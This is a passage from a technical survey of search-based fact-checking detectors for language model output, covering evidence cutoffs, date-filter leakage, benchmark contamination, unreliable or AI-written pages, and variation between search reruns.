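The language model that applies these rules may assume a different current date, possibly years after the validation date. PASS-FC therefore writes "Now" in the instructions instead of a date. After the model works out the claim period, a program replaces "Now" with the validation date, so the result doesn't depend on the day of the run.

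A claim counts as supported only if the evidence covers its whole period. A page that describes the Madagascar zone in 2015 can't support a claim about 2024. PASS-FC leaves this comparison to the judge, which receives the date with the claim and sometimes applies the rule loosely. In the reactor example, it accepted a count from 1 August as evidence about 26 July. A six-day gap doesn't matter for most facts about power stations, but it does for a share price.

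Zhuang measured the effect of temporal grounding by removing it from a version that used GPT-4o-mini. Average accuracy over five test lists fell from 76.0% to 74.1%. The largest drop was on FacTool's list of 233 claims, from 81.1% to 77.3%, or about nine claims. These effects are small but probably not just noise, since a rerun of one list two months later changed accuracy by no more than half a point. Most claims on such lists presumably have the same answer in any year.

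The rule for undated claims matters more when a detector scores a model's new output, because chatbots often state facts without a date. The sensible default is the date the model wrote the text, so the operator has to store that date. If the operator scores January's answers in June and uses June as the default, the model loses points for events it couldn't have known about.

### Setting an evidence cutoff

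An evidence cutoff is a date after which no page may serve as evidence. It limits when a page appeared, whereas the claim period limits the time the page describes. The two can conflict, because the best source on 2023 may have appeared in 2024. The EIA count that decided the reactor example is dated six days after 26 July 2023, which was also Zhuang's cutoff for FacTool's list, so a strict cutoff on that date would have excluded the count.

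Operators accept this loss when they test a detector on old claims, because a cutoff limits the detector to the pages that someone could have found when the claim was new. A detector that checks text on the day it is written doesn't need a cutoff.

*OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is a detector in which a small language model decides when to search, when to open a page and when to stop. Its cutoff is the day the claim came out, and it applies this cutoff twice. The search tool drops every result that was published later or whose date it can't establish, and a second tool runs the same test on any page the model tries to open. Rejecting undated pages is cautious, but it also discards sound sources, so a claim that only those sources support will look unsupported.

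*VERITAS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) requires every test on its benchmark, a collection of fact-checked claims that grows each quarter, to cut off evidence at the claim's release date. In the paper's own tests, a model could search up to five times per claim. Serper returned ten results for each search, a filter kept those from before the claim date, and a program tried to fetch the full text of the top three.

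Both designs need a correct date for the claim as well as for the page. Rothermel and colleagues discarded about 1,200 fact-checks, 0.3% of those they collected, as errors because the claim was dated later than the fact-check itself. This check would not catch a wrong claim date that was no later than the fact-check, and the cutoff would then be wrong too.

### Why date filters let newer information through

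A filter on publication dates works only if the dates are right and the pages stay unchanged. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives three reasons why date-restricted search fails. Publishers edit pages without changing the stated date, sidebars and comments add newer material to old pages, and the search engine may not have the correct date for a page's first appearance. In one example, a search for the Japanese organisation Nihon Hidankyo, limited to January to September 2024, returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned the organisation's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced that October.

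They also point out that a search engine may rank old pages using later information. Even if every page in the results predates the cutoff, their order may reflect what turned out to be important.

*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how common the problem is. The researchers used 393 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries per question. With the date filter set to the day the question opened, the researchers collected about 100 pages per question from each of Google and DuckDuckGo. Another model rated how much each page revealed about the outcome.

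| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with information from after the cutoff | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly pointed to the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that stated the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Two people rated 134 of the pages, and the model gave the same rating on 76% of them. Most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings. Later information appeared more often in pages retrieved for older cutoffs, since older pages have had more time to change. On Google, 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

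The missile question illustrates two of the causes. The date filter returned a missile database that first appeared in 2017, but its editors had since added launches up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose main text had not been updated, but a list of related articles beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. In other cases the stated date was wrong. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but reported that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal an answer by omission. A CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and included no war, which answered a 2021 question about whether there would be one by 2024.

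OpenFC's second check wouldn't catch the page about Finland, because it tests the same kind of stated date. The tool used with VERITAS has a similar weakness, because it filters search results by date but then fetches each page as it stands on the day of the run. The reactor example may be another case, since the results included an EIA page with a count from April 2024, nine months after the cutoff.

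The shares of questions in the table overstate the risk for a typical detector, which reads far fewer than 100 pages. El Lahib and colleagues examined 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page stating the answer. On average, 2.6 pages per question stated the answer. A detector that reads ten results would often miss all of these pages, unless the engine ranked them near the top.

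When a model reads such pages, the effect is large. El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, forecast the 93 outcomes and measured its Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with pages free of later information, and 0.108 with only the pages that strongly pointed to the answer or stated it. In a real search, those pages would be mixed with dozens of others, so the gain would probably be smaller. Forecasting is also the worst case, because the answer doesn't exist before the cutoff. A page published after the cutoff does no harm when the claim is about a fact that was already settled, such as the height of the Burj Khalifa.

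### What published fact-checks do to a score

When journalists have already checked a claim, their published fact-checks reveal more about the reference answer than any other pages. Evidence that gives away the answer like this is called leakage. *Complex Claim Verification with Evidence Retrieved in the Wild* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of leakage on an early detector for political claims.

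1. A language model turns the claim into ten yes-or-no questions.
2. Each question goes to the Bing Search API, which has since closed, and the detector keeps ten pages per question.
3. A program extracts the text. It fails on about a third of the addresses because of paywalls, PDF files and blocks on scraping.
4. A keyword search picks the passages closest to the questions, and the detector keeps the four best documents.
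5. The language model summarises each document with respect to the claim.
6. A smaller model, trained on 800 labelled claims, reads the summaries and chooses one of six ratings, from "true" to "pants on fire".

The labels came from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, and Chen and colleagues always excluded its pages. They varied what else the detector could read and tested each version on 200 claims.

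| Evidence allowed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Any page outside PolitiFact | 49.0% |
| No pages from fact-checking sites | 33.5% |
| Only pages from before the claim | 33.5% |
| Both limits | 33.0% |
| No evidence, only the claim and its speaker and venue | 25.5% |

Either limit alone removed about two thirds of the benefit of searching. On another 200 claims, which the researchers had used to choose between versions of the final model, the two limits together reduced performance by 10 points instead of 16.

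The date limit also changed most of the evidence. With fact-checking sites excluded in both cases, the Jaccard overlap between the URLs found with and without the date limit was 0.12. Yet accuracy differed by only half a percentage point, or one claim out of 200. The detector had therefore benefited from other people's verdicts on the same claims, and later pages in general had helped it little.

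A list of blocked sites can't remove all of these verdicts. One claim, from 10 October 2016, was that emergency-room visits for illnesses like salmonella had risen after San Francisco banned plastic bags. A search returned an *Austin American-Statesman* article from the following month that rated the claim "Mostly False" and cited PolitiFact. The newspaper isn't a fact-checking site, so only the date limit excludes the article. When a politician repeats a claim that fact-checkers rejected years earlier, the old fact-check passes the date limit, and only the list of blocked sites removes it.

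OpenFC uses both limits. It blocks 29 fact-checking domains and any address containing a pattern such as "/fact-check". The patterns remove a newspaper's fact-checking section but keep its news. Such a list is bound to have gaps, since the claims in VERITAS alone come from 104 fact-checking organisations.

Leakage is normal when searches have no limits. Chen and colleagues examined MultiFC, an older collection of fact-checked claims whose evidence came from unrestricted Google searches. For 82.7% of its 15,379 claims, the top ten results included at least one page from a site on their blocked list.

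Their accuracy figures are too old to predict how a current judge would do, but a stronger judge can copy a published verdict at least as easily as the older ones could. The limits should apply only in tests, because in everyday use a detector that finds the fact-check helps someone who wants to know whether an old rumour is true. In a test, a score that depends on fact-checks overstates how well the detector will handle claims that nobody has checked yet.

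### Test answers on the web

The test lists are also a source of leakage. Researchers publish them on sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, and other websites copy them, so a system that searches the web during a test may find the test itself. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with six sets of medical questions and distinguishes three types of contamination.

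- **Benchmark metadata leakage** occurs when a search returns an address that names the test or belongs to a site known to host such material. The researchers detected it by matching addresses against a list of patterns.
- **Question-context leakage** occurs when a page contains the question's wording or the passage behind it, but not the answer. They looked for long stretches of text that the page and the question share.
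- **Explicit answer leakage** occurs when a page contains both the question and its answer. A language model looked for these cases. It found 83% of those that people had identified in one set, with no false alarms.

Most of their tests used Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent that searches and reads web pages over many steps. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent came across the answers to 507 of the 2,089 questions. It got about 95% of these right, compared with 84% of the questions where it had found only metadata. If the leaked questions were otherwise equally hard, the leaks raised its overall score by about 2.5 points, to 87.3%.

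Wang, Zhang and colleagues estimate that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, based on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test. This matches the gap between the agent's score on all of these questions (24.8%) and its score on those without any contamination (20.8%). But the agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, which can account for at most two points of the gap. The questions that led it to benchmark sites may have been easier for it. On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, the agent scored lower when metadata had leaked (88.0%) than when it hadn't (92.8%).

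Frequent leakage doesn't always inflate scores much. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but its score was already 97% without web search, so it had little room to improve and reached 99% with it.

These are exam questions, and nobody has shown inflation of the same size for lists of claims. But FacTool's list and others like it are also public, with their labels. Zhuang reasoned that such lists carry no additional risk of leakage because their claims don't come from fact-checking sites, but the medical results cast doubt on that. OpenFC's blocked list includes fact-checkers but no sites that host datasets. An operator can add those sites and search the saved evidence for the test list's name and the exact wording of its claims.

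Answers can still leak when the search is restricted to trusted sources. An agent from the company Valyu, which appears to search curated collections such as the medical database PubMed, retrieved no leaked answers on the 100 MedQA questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

The answer can also be in a judge's training data, and limiting search can't prevent that. Rothermel and colleagues tested models without search on claims from 2020 to early 2026. They scored each verdict by its squared error, on a scale where 0 is perfect and a model that always answers "not enough information" gets about 1. The average error was roughly 0.6 for claims from before a model's training data ended and above 0.8 for later ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from around 0.3 to over 0.7. The researchers therefore recommend testing on the newest quarter of claims,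 which can't yet be in the models' training data.

### Values that change by the hour

Even a cutoff on the right day is too coarse for some claims. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) encountered this problem in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, an audit of the summaries that Google generates above its search results. They collected 7,583 summaries in March and April 2026, split them into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the pages that the summary cited. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims overall, but only 48.2% in the category "Climate".

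Most queries in that category were about the weather. The summaries took temperatures and wind speeds from Google's live data, while the cited weather pages changed continuously. By the time the researchers' program saved those pages, often hours or days later, they showed different numbers, so the judge marked the claims as unsupported or wrong. Queries about school closures caused the same problem in "Jobs & Education", as did some weather and product queries in other categories.

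Xu and colleagues then recalculated the rates without these queries. "Jobs & Education" rose from 76.9% to 87.7%, and every category except "Climate" was between 85.9% and 94.8%. They attribute the low rates to the measurement, not to Google's summaries. That is plausible, but without copies of the pages from the right moment they can't confirm that the excluded claims were correct. An operator who removes such claims from a score should count them as unchecked and report their number.

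A dated source doesn't always settle a claim about a fast-changing number. PASS-FC checked the claim that more than 225,000 people had died of Covid-19, which it dated to 30 October 2020. Its first search found a US count of 219,660 for 28 October, and the judge rejected the claim. A second search found 222,625 for 30 October from the same source and at least 226,711 in a Spanish-language CNN report. The judge then accepted the claim, but wrongly stated that 222,625 is more than 225,000. The claimed figure lies between two counts of the same deaths, so the verdict depends on the choice of source as well as the date.

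The safest way to check a live value is to save the evidence when the model writes its answer. Later, a detector can still check the claim against a source that keeps a timestamped record, such as a weather station's hourly log, but not against a page that shows only the current value, whatever date the search engine gives that page.

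## Handling unreliable pages and claims with no pages

A page with the right date can still be wrong. Search engines rank pages largely by how well they match the query and how popular they are, and neither guarantees accuracy. PageRank, the formula behind early versions of Google, scores a page by the links that point to it, but people also link to pages that are wrong. The judge model may not correct for this. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Wan and colleagues in which language models gave more weight to how closely a page matched the question than to signs of credibility such as scientific references.

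### Four ways the evidence can fail

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) introduced a Japanese test set called JSFactCheckBench. In one example, a chatbot told a user that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money. This is false because ambulances in Japan are free, although the hospital may charge for treatment. A detector that checks claims like this one can go wrong in four ways.

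A page with false information can support a false claim. For example, if a travel blog wrongly says that Japanese ambulances charge a fee and the search engine ranks it first, the judge has explicit support for that claim.

A true page can rank too low for the detector to use it. If the detector reads ten results and a government page that says ambulances are free comes twelfth, the judge never receives it. The same query can also return a page in one run and miss it in another. In *Automated Query Generation for Evidence Collection from Web Search Engines*, Prieto-Chavana, Weeds and Weir (2023) had annotators use Bing to find an evidence page for each of several hundred claims from British newspapers. The researchers then ran each query 12 times on three different days. They dropped the claims whose page appeared in fewer than half of the runs, which left 390.

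Snippets can contradict one another or omit a decisive word, as in the earlier example of the Jeddah Tower. Song and colleagues found a real case of omission with the claim "Google Angular supports dependency injection". The snippets didn't mention that Google maintains Angular, a tool for building web applications, but a notice at the end of the page did. Contradictions are common when questions are hard. In Selvam and Ghosh's test, 21 to 28 of the 100 questions, depending on the search provider, returned at least one result that contradicted the correct answer.

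Finally, there may be no page that settles the claim. A chatbot might correctly state how many ambulances a small town owned in 1987 even though nobody has put the figure online. More often, pages about the subject exist but leave out the detail. Niwa and colleagues collected an average of 9.4 pages per claim from trusted websites, and only two of their 1,913 claims had no page at all. Yet 29.2% of the claims were labeled "not enough info", which normally meant that none of three annotators had found evidence either way.

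### When missing evidence counts as falsehood

Suppose a response contains 100 claims, of which 90 are true. The detector rejects the 10 false claims and finds support for 80 of the true ones, but its searches return nothing about the other 10. If its only verdicts are "supported" and "not supported", it reports a precision of 80% for a response that is 90% accurate. Another response with 85 true claims out of 100, all about famous subjects that the web covers well, would score 85% and rank higher despite having more errors.

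Adding a third verdict, "undecided", shows how uncertain the accuracy score is. The first response then has 80 supported claims, 10 refuted and 10 undecided. If the supported and refuted verdicts are right, its accuracy is between 80% (if every undecided claim is false) and 90% (if every one is true).

Some operators leave undecided claims out of the calculation, which gives 80/90, or 89%. This is close to the true figure only because all the undecided claims in the example are true. Searches often find nothing about details that a model has invented, either. If the detector had refuted only four of the false claims and found nothing about the other six, the result would be 80/84, or 95%, which is too high. Leaving out undecided claims also rewards a model for writing things that nobody can check.

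Measured accuracy can depend heavily on how undecided claims are counted. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory. Of 1,000 articles sampled at random, 567 had a Wikipedia counterpart on the same subject. A judge model extracted up to ten claims from each of these 567 generated articles and compared them with Wikipedia. On average, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of an article's claims, contradicted 1.2% and left 30.5% undecided. Counting undecided claims as false makes the articles 68% accurate, while leaving those claims out makes them 97% accurate.

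Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model's problem is mostly a lack of coverage in the reference source, not hallucination. Their data don't settle this, because invented details about a real person and true but obscure ones are both missing from Wikipedia. The low rate of contradiction shows only that the model seldom disagreed with Wikipedia.

The data show how strongly a subject's obscurity affects a score. Saeed and Razniewski compared two sets of GPT-5-mini's articles: those on subjects that two other models had also chosen, and those from its own wider selection. Wikipedia supported 88.6% of the claims in the first set and 78.6% in the second. Among the claims that Wikipedia either supported or contradicted, the supported share was nearly the same (98.5% and 97.8%). A detector with two verdicts would report a ten-point drop in accuracy, although most of the change was in how much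 Wikipedia could confirm.

### Detectors that can leave a claim undecided

The third verdict is older than search-based detectors. *FEVER* (2018), a large set of claims to check against Wikipedia, used "not enough info" for claims that nothing in Wikipedia could support or refute. Professional fact-checkers often rate a claim as false when nobody has produced evidence for it. Annotators for *AVeriTeC* (2023) had to label such claims "not enough evidence", whatever the fact-checker's rating.

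Current systems differ in how they treat missing and conflicting evidence. One of them, *FactBench* (2024), is a benchmark for chatbot answers and has its own detector.

| System or dataset | No evidence settles the claim | Evidence conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | not supported | supported or not supported |
| FactBench | undecidable | no separate rule |
| PASS-FC | inconclusive | inconclusive |
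| ElementCheck | not enough evidence | not enough evidence |
| AVeriTeC | not enough evidence | a separate label |

FactBench labels a claim "unsupported" only if the evidence contradicts it, while SAFE's "not supported" also covers claims for which it found no evidence. The shares of "unsupported" claims in two papers may therefore not be comparable.

PASS-FC and ElementCheck use the same label for missing and conflicting evidence, although the two call for different responses. An operator can search again when evidence is missing, but has to decide which source to trust when it conflicts. *ElementCheck*'s instructions let the judge refute a claim only if no search result supports the disputed part. This rule avoids hasty verdicts, but it also makes it easy for one bad page to prevent a correct one. If nine pages say that Japanese ambulances are free and one blog says they charge, the judge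 must label the false claim that they charge "not enough evidence" instead of "refute".

Tests often penalise a detector for leaving claims undecided. Most of the datasets Zhuang used to test PASS-FC have only true and false labels, so every "inconclusive" verdict counts as an error, whereas a guess would sometimes be right. The same penalty applies to detectors that abstain when their confidence is low. Reporting the share of undecided claims alongside the accuracy on the rest shows how often a detector abstains and how often its verdicts are correct.

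### SealQA, a test built from misleading searches

*SealQA*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, tests how well models answer questions when search results are poor. Six researchers spent eight months writing the questions, averaging more than an hour on each. They labelled the search results for each question as conflicting if they mixed correct and misleading answers, or unhelpful if they contained no correct answer.

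The main set, Seal-0, contains the hardest 111 questions from a broader set of 254 called Seal-Hard. For Seal-0, Pham and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their smaller versions and Llama 4 Scout all failed in 10 to 15 attempts. Scores of zero for those models on Seal-0 therefore result from how the researchers chose the questions.

Scores have risen quickly since then. In March 2026, *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* reported the best Seal-0 result among the models it compared. In October, *Web$hell* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that stores web pages in a structured form so that a model can search within them.

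| Model and search method | Seal-0 | Seal-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with ChatGPT's search | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| o3 with ChatGPT's search | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5 with ChatGPT's search | 43.2% | 63.8% |
| MiroThinker-H1 | 61.3% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with Web$hell | – | 72.0% |

Some of the rise may come from leakage. Pham and colleagues tested GPT-5 after publishing the questions and could not stop it from finding them online. Kim and colleagues blocked pages on Hugging Face that contained the reference answers, so leakage is less likely to explain their result.

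The 72.0% is also far above the 25% to 26% that Selvam and Ghosh measured with GPT-5.4 on 100 Seal-Hard questions in May 2026. The studies differ in both the model and the amount of reading. Selvam and Ghosh's agent had at most ten turns and tried to open about one page per question. Kim and colleagues allowed 100 turns, and their tool downloaded the top pages after every search. Three other methods with the same model and turn limit as Web$hell scored between 64.6% and 66.5%, so Web$hell itself accounts for only a small part of the difference.

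Search results made some models less accurate. DeepSeek-R1 answered 22.4% of Seal-Hard questions correctly from memory but only 11.0% when Pham and colleagues put Google results into its prompt. Its score fell from 35.6% to 14.8% on questions whose answer had last changed before 2024, and rose from 0% to 5.4% on questions with answers from 2025. The search results supplied facts too recent for the model's training data, but they also led it to give wrong answers to many questions it had answered correctly from memory.

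Models scored somewhat lower on questions with unhelpful search results (30.0% for o3) than on those with conflicting results (34.7%). Pham and colleagues conclude that unhelpful results lower scores more, but DeepSeek-R1 showed about as large a gap without search (20.9% and 23.6%) as with it (9.1% and 12.5%). The questions with unhelpful results may just be harder.

Finding the right page solves only part of the problem. When Pham and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 only a page that contained or implied the answer, it got 48.0% of the questions right. Five researchers who hadn't written the questions tried a sample of 50, with 15 minutes and unlimited Google searches for each. They averaged 38.8%, and the best scored 64.0%.

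SealQA is more useful as a source of hard cases for testing a detector. An operator could turn each question into a true claim and a false one, and see how often misleading search results change the detector's verdict. SealQA scores don't directly measure a detector's accuracy, because the models tested have to produce an answer, while a detector only has to accept or reject one.

### AI-written pages and circular confirmation

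Language models wrote some of the pages that a detector may find. The most visible example is Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI launched in 2025. Saeed and Razniewski checked claims from Grokipedia's versions of 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia supported 79.1% of the claims, contradicted 1.8% and left 19.1% undecided. When they used 133 trusted websites instead, the sites supported 73.4%, contradicted 1.7% and left 24.9% undecided.

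The audit found few of Grokipedia's claims clearly wrong, and even its figure of 1.8% may be too high. A person who rechecked 99 of the same judge's verdicts on other articles counted 24 contradictions where the judge had counted 33. But heavily edited Wikipedia articles cover popular subjects, for which a detector can find plenty of other pages. Grokipedia may be less reliable on obscure subjects, where errors matter more because there are fewer pages to compare it with. The audit also covers only one website, so it can't show how often search engines return AI-written pages in general.

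Grokipedia poses another problem because its text resembles Wikipedia's. Saeed and Razniewski measured how similar its word use was to Wikipedia's on a scale from 0 to 1. Grokipedia scored 0.49, compared with 0.26 for articles that GPT-5-mini wrote from memory on the same subjects. They take this as a sign that Grokipedia partly rewrites Wikipedia. If so, a mistake in Wikipedia can appear on both sites, and a judge that counts agreeing pages will treat one source as two.

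AI-written pages also make circular confirmation possible. A language model makes a false claim, someone publishes the text, and a search engine indexes the page. When a detector later checks the same claim, it finds the page and accepts the claim as true. The model being tested might even have written the page.

The scale of AI publishing makes this a realistic concern. Saeed and Razniewski have put their collection online, including the million articles by GPT-5-mini. Wikipedia covers about 57% of the subjects. The judge extracted up to ten claims per article, and Wikipedia contradicted 1.2% of them. At that rate, the articles on subjects Wikipedia covers would contain up to 68,000 contradicted claims. A notice on the site identifies the text as written by a model, but a search snippet may not include it.

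The accuracy tests of SAFE, FacTool, VeriScore and PASS-FC didn't record who or what had written the supporting pages, so they can't show how often circular confirmation occurs. An operator could measure it by collecting false claims that the detector accepted and tracing each supporting page to its origin. A page that appeared after the model's answer and shares its wording would be a likely case of circular confirmation. Using only pages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would avoid most AI-written text, but the detector couldn't check recent facts. Date filters are also unreliable, as El Lahib and colleagues found.

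A similar circularity can arise inside the judge's prompt. Niwa and colleagues gave judges the passage that settled each claim, then added the chatbot's full answer for context. This raised the share of claims that the Japanese model LLM-jp-4 labelled as supported from 54% to 93%, although its instructions were to judge only the claim. The model seems to have treated the answer as evidence for the claims taken from it. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 were much less affected. The simplest precaution is to rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone and leave the answer out of the prompt.

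People also publish misleading pages deliberately to influence search results, and a detector has no built-in way to tell them from honest ones.

### Restricting evidence to trusted sites

An operator can keep out many bad pages by accepting evidence only from a list of trusted domains. A blocklist lets in every bad site that its makers don't know about. Niwa and colleagues built a list of 1,397 trusted domains for Japan. It covers government bodies, universities, companies and other registered organisations, members of the national newspaper association, and sites that Japanese Wikipedia cites repeatedly. It leaves out blogs, whose authors are often anonymous.

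GPT-5.1 had a macro-F1 score of 0.55 when it worked from memory and 0.70 when it was given extracts from up to ten listed pages. Macro-F1 gives each of the three verdicts equal weight. The test was easier than a real search, though, because the extract from the page the annotators had relied on always contained the decisive passage. Niwa and colleagues also didn't compare the list with an unrestricted search, so the gain shows the value of evidence in general and not of the list.

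Searching only trusted domains leaves many claims without evidence. Saeed and Razniewski searched their 133 domains for 433 subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover and found no usable page for 28.2% of them. When they found pages, those pages supported an average of 57.6% of an article's claims. The average falls to 41% if articles with no usable page are counted as having no supported claims. They searched only for the subject's name and read at most three pages, so searching for each claim would probably find evidence for more of them.

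Some topics also lose more coverage than others. The model DeepSeek-V3 wrote articles about the US civil rights movement and about Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia. Wikipedia contradicted 2.3% of the claims on each topic, but it left 17.4% undecided on the first and 24.8% on the second. It had no article for 17% of the subjects on the first topic and 30% on the second. A detector that counts undecided claims as false would therefore give the model a lower score for writing about Southeast Asia. A list of trusted sites can produce the same bias if most of the sites are Western or in English.

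A trusted domain can also have poor pages. Niwa and colleagues acknowledge that their list doesn't distinguish between pages on the same site. The list also allows what companies publish about their own products. They excluded PDF files because long documents would have taken annotators too much time, but governments publish many reports and statistics in that format.

PASS-FC uses a language model to choose trusted sites for each claim. For a claim about a theme park in Singapore, the model kept an official tourism site and dropped Reddit. When Zhuang removed this step, average accuracy over five lists of claims fell from 76.0% to 74.4%. The largest drop was on a list of 191 scientific claims, from 85.9% to 82.2%, or about seven claims. On two of the other lists, accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. Choosing sources therefore seems most useful in fields where expert publications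 differ sharply from the rest of the web. However, the choice depends on which sites the model rates as reliable, and it may change when the operator switches models.

Source ratings are a milder alternative, because the judge still sees every page but gives some pages more weight. Prieto-Chavana and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Popat and colleagues that rated websites by PageRank and by AlexaRank, a measure of traffic. The ratings had little effect on the verdicts, possibly because they measured popularity, which search engines already take into account. Ratings by human reviewers could add more, but the reviewers' biases would also affect the verdicts.

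### Reading whole pages

A full page can supply a word missing from the snippet, but this seems to help with few claims. Song and colleagues read the full pages for 15 claims that the snippets had left undecided, and could confirm only the one about Google Angular. Prieto-Chavana and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Karadzhov and colleagues in which full pages and snippets gave almost the same results. Full pages help more with hard questions. In Selvam and Ghosh's test, they supplied the first sufficient evidence for 3 to 8 of the 100 questions, depending on the provider.

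The agent in that test also chose its pages poorly. For 30 questions, Brave returned a page that contained enough evidence, but the agent opened such a page for only three. It could still answer some of the others from the snippets alone. A detector that always opens the top few pages would avoid the agent's bad choices, but would still miss useful pages further down.

Longer texts are harder to judge, especially for smaller models. When Niwa and colleagues replaced the decisive passage with a longer extract from the same page, macro-F1 fell by between 0.03 and 0.12 for all six models. When they gave the models extracts from up to ten pages, the four smaller models lost another 0.05 to 0.11, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost almost nothing.

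Accuracy also depends on how the model reads the pages. Pham and colleagues put one useful document and many misleading ones in a single prompt. With the useful document first, increasing the number of misleading documents from 12 to 30 cut GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 24.0% to 3.9%, but GPT-4.1 mini's only from 32.7% to 29.5%. Kim and colleagues instead stored the pages and let GPT-5.6 Luna search within them. Adding up to 400 irrelevant pages hardly affected its accuracy.

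Such thorough reading is expensive for a detector. Kim and colleagues compared their method with three others, the cheapest of which cost an average of $0.063 per question across SealQA and a second set of search tasks. At that price, checking a biography with 30 claims would cost about $1.90, ten times what SAFE cost per response. An operator can save money by opening pages only when the snippets leave a claim undecided.

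### Searching more than once

Further queries can find pages that the first one missed, especially if they use different words or another language. PASS-FC normally adds searches in other languages in only about 5% of cases. When Zhuang made it add them every time it repeated a search, average accuracy rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, and the run took about 10% longer. Searching in other languages is one of the few remedies that widen coverage, since a country's own newspapers may have more on a claim about that country.

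More results also bring in more noise. In a test on 100 claims, Zhuang found that PASS-FC found more of the known evidence as the number of snippets per query grew, but its macro-F1 peaked at ten snippets and then fell. Many claims stay undecided even after further searching. Song and colleagues set aside the Angular claim and two that were too vague to check, then searched Google again for the remaining 12. They found only weak evidence against one and nothing decisive about the rest.

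The rule for when to search again can bias the results. PASS-FC starts another round only if its first verdict is "contradicted" or "inconclusive", so it rechecks claims it wrongly rejected but not those it wrongly accepted. This makes sense if most errors are wrongful rejections, as Amatya and colleagues found for VeriScore. But each extra search is also another chance to retrieve a page that supports a false claim. An operator can measure this effect by running the second search on a sample of accepted claims too and counting how many verdicts change.

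## Measuring whether results and verdicts change between runs

A detector that checks the same claims twice can reach different verdicts for three reasons. With ranking noise, identical queries sent at the same moment return different results, for example because they reach different servers or because the engine is testing a new ranking on some users. With retrieval drift, a query's results change over weeks and months as pages appear, disappear and change rank. With judge noise, the judge's verdict changes even when the claim and the evidence are identical.

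The three causes need different remedies. Reusing saved search results keeps ranking noise and retrieval drift out of a later run, but it doesn't remove judge noise. An operator who blames the search engine for variation caused by the judge may therefore pay for a new provider and see no improvement.

### Ranking noise

Grossman and colleagues measured ranking noise by sending each of 100 queries to Google twice at the same time. Audits of Google in the early 2010s had already paired searches this way, because a difference between two users' results means little unless it exceeds the difference between two identical searches. Grossman and colleagues also varied the simulated city and device, and compared the sources that Google's AI Overviews cited.

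| What differed between the two searches | Google results, Jaccard | Google results, RBO | AI Overview sources, Jaccard | AI Overview sources, RBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| City | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Device | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| City and device | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

An overlap of 0.78 is slightly lower than that of two nine-result lists that share eight results, so about one result in nine differed between simultaneous searches even with every setting fixed. The sources varied more when a language model helped choose them.

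Small changes in a query's wording can also change the search results. Grossman and colleagues made cosmetic edits to 200 queries, such as replacing "what is" with "what's", "United States" with "U.S.", or adding a question mark. The RBO between Google's results for the original and the edited query was 0.74, compared with 0.86 for an exact repeat. In most detectors, a language model writes the queries and may phrase them differently in each run. An operator who wants to measure the search engine alone therefore has to store the queries and resend them unchanged.

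These figures are averages over whole first pages, so a detector that reads only three results per claim may get more or less noise. Its operator can measure the noise by sending each query in a sample twice at the same time.

### Three reruns after weeks or months

At least three groups have repeated an experiment with a search-based detector to see whether drift affects its accuracy.

Chen and colleagues sent the same queries to Bing again after one week and after two months, then ran the rest of their political fact-checker on the newly retrieved pages. Zhuang repeated the main PASS-FC experiment after two months on one dataset, Factcheck-GPT. It contains more than 600 labelled claims, many of them from ChatGPT's answers.

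The largest rerun is in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), from the group that built SAGE. It used 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one page. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, answered the questions and then judged whether its own answers were correct. It judged from memory when it was confident, read three Google results from Serper when it wasn't, and abstained if it remained unsure. About three months later, the researchers sent the questions to Serper again and had the model judge the answers with the new results, but left the verdicts from memory unchanged.

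| | Chen and colleagues | Zhuang | Badshah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Bing | Google, through Serper | Google, through Serper |
| Time between runs | one week and two months | two months | about three months |
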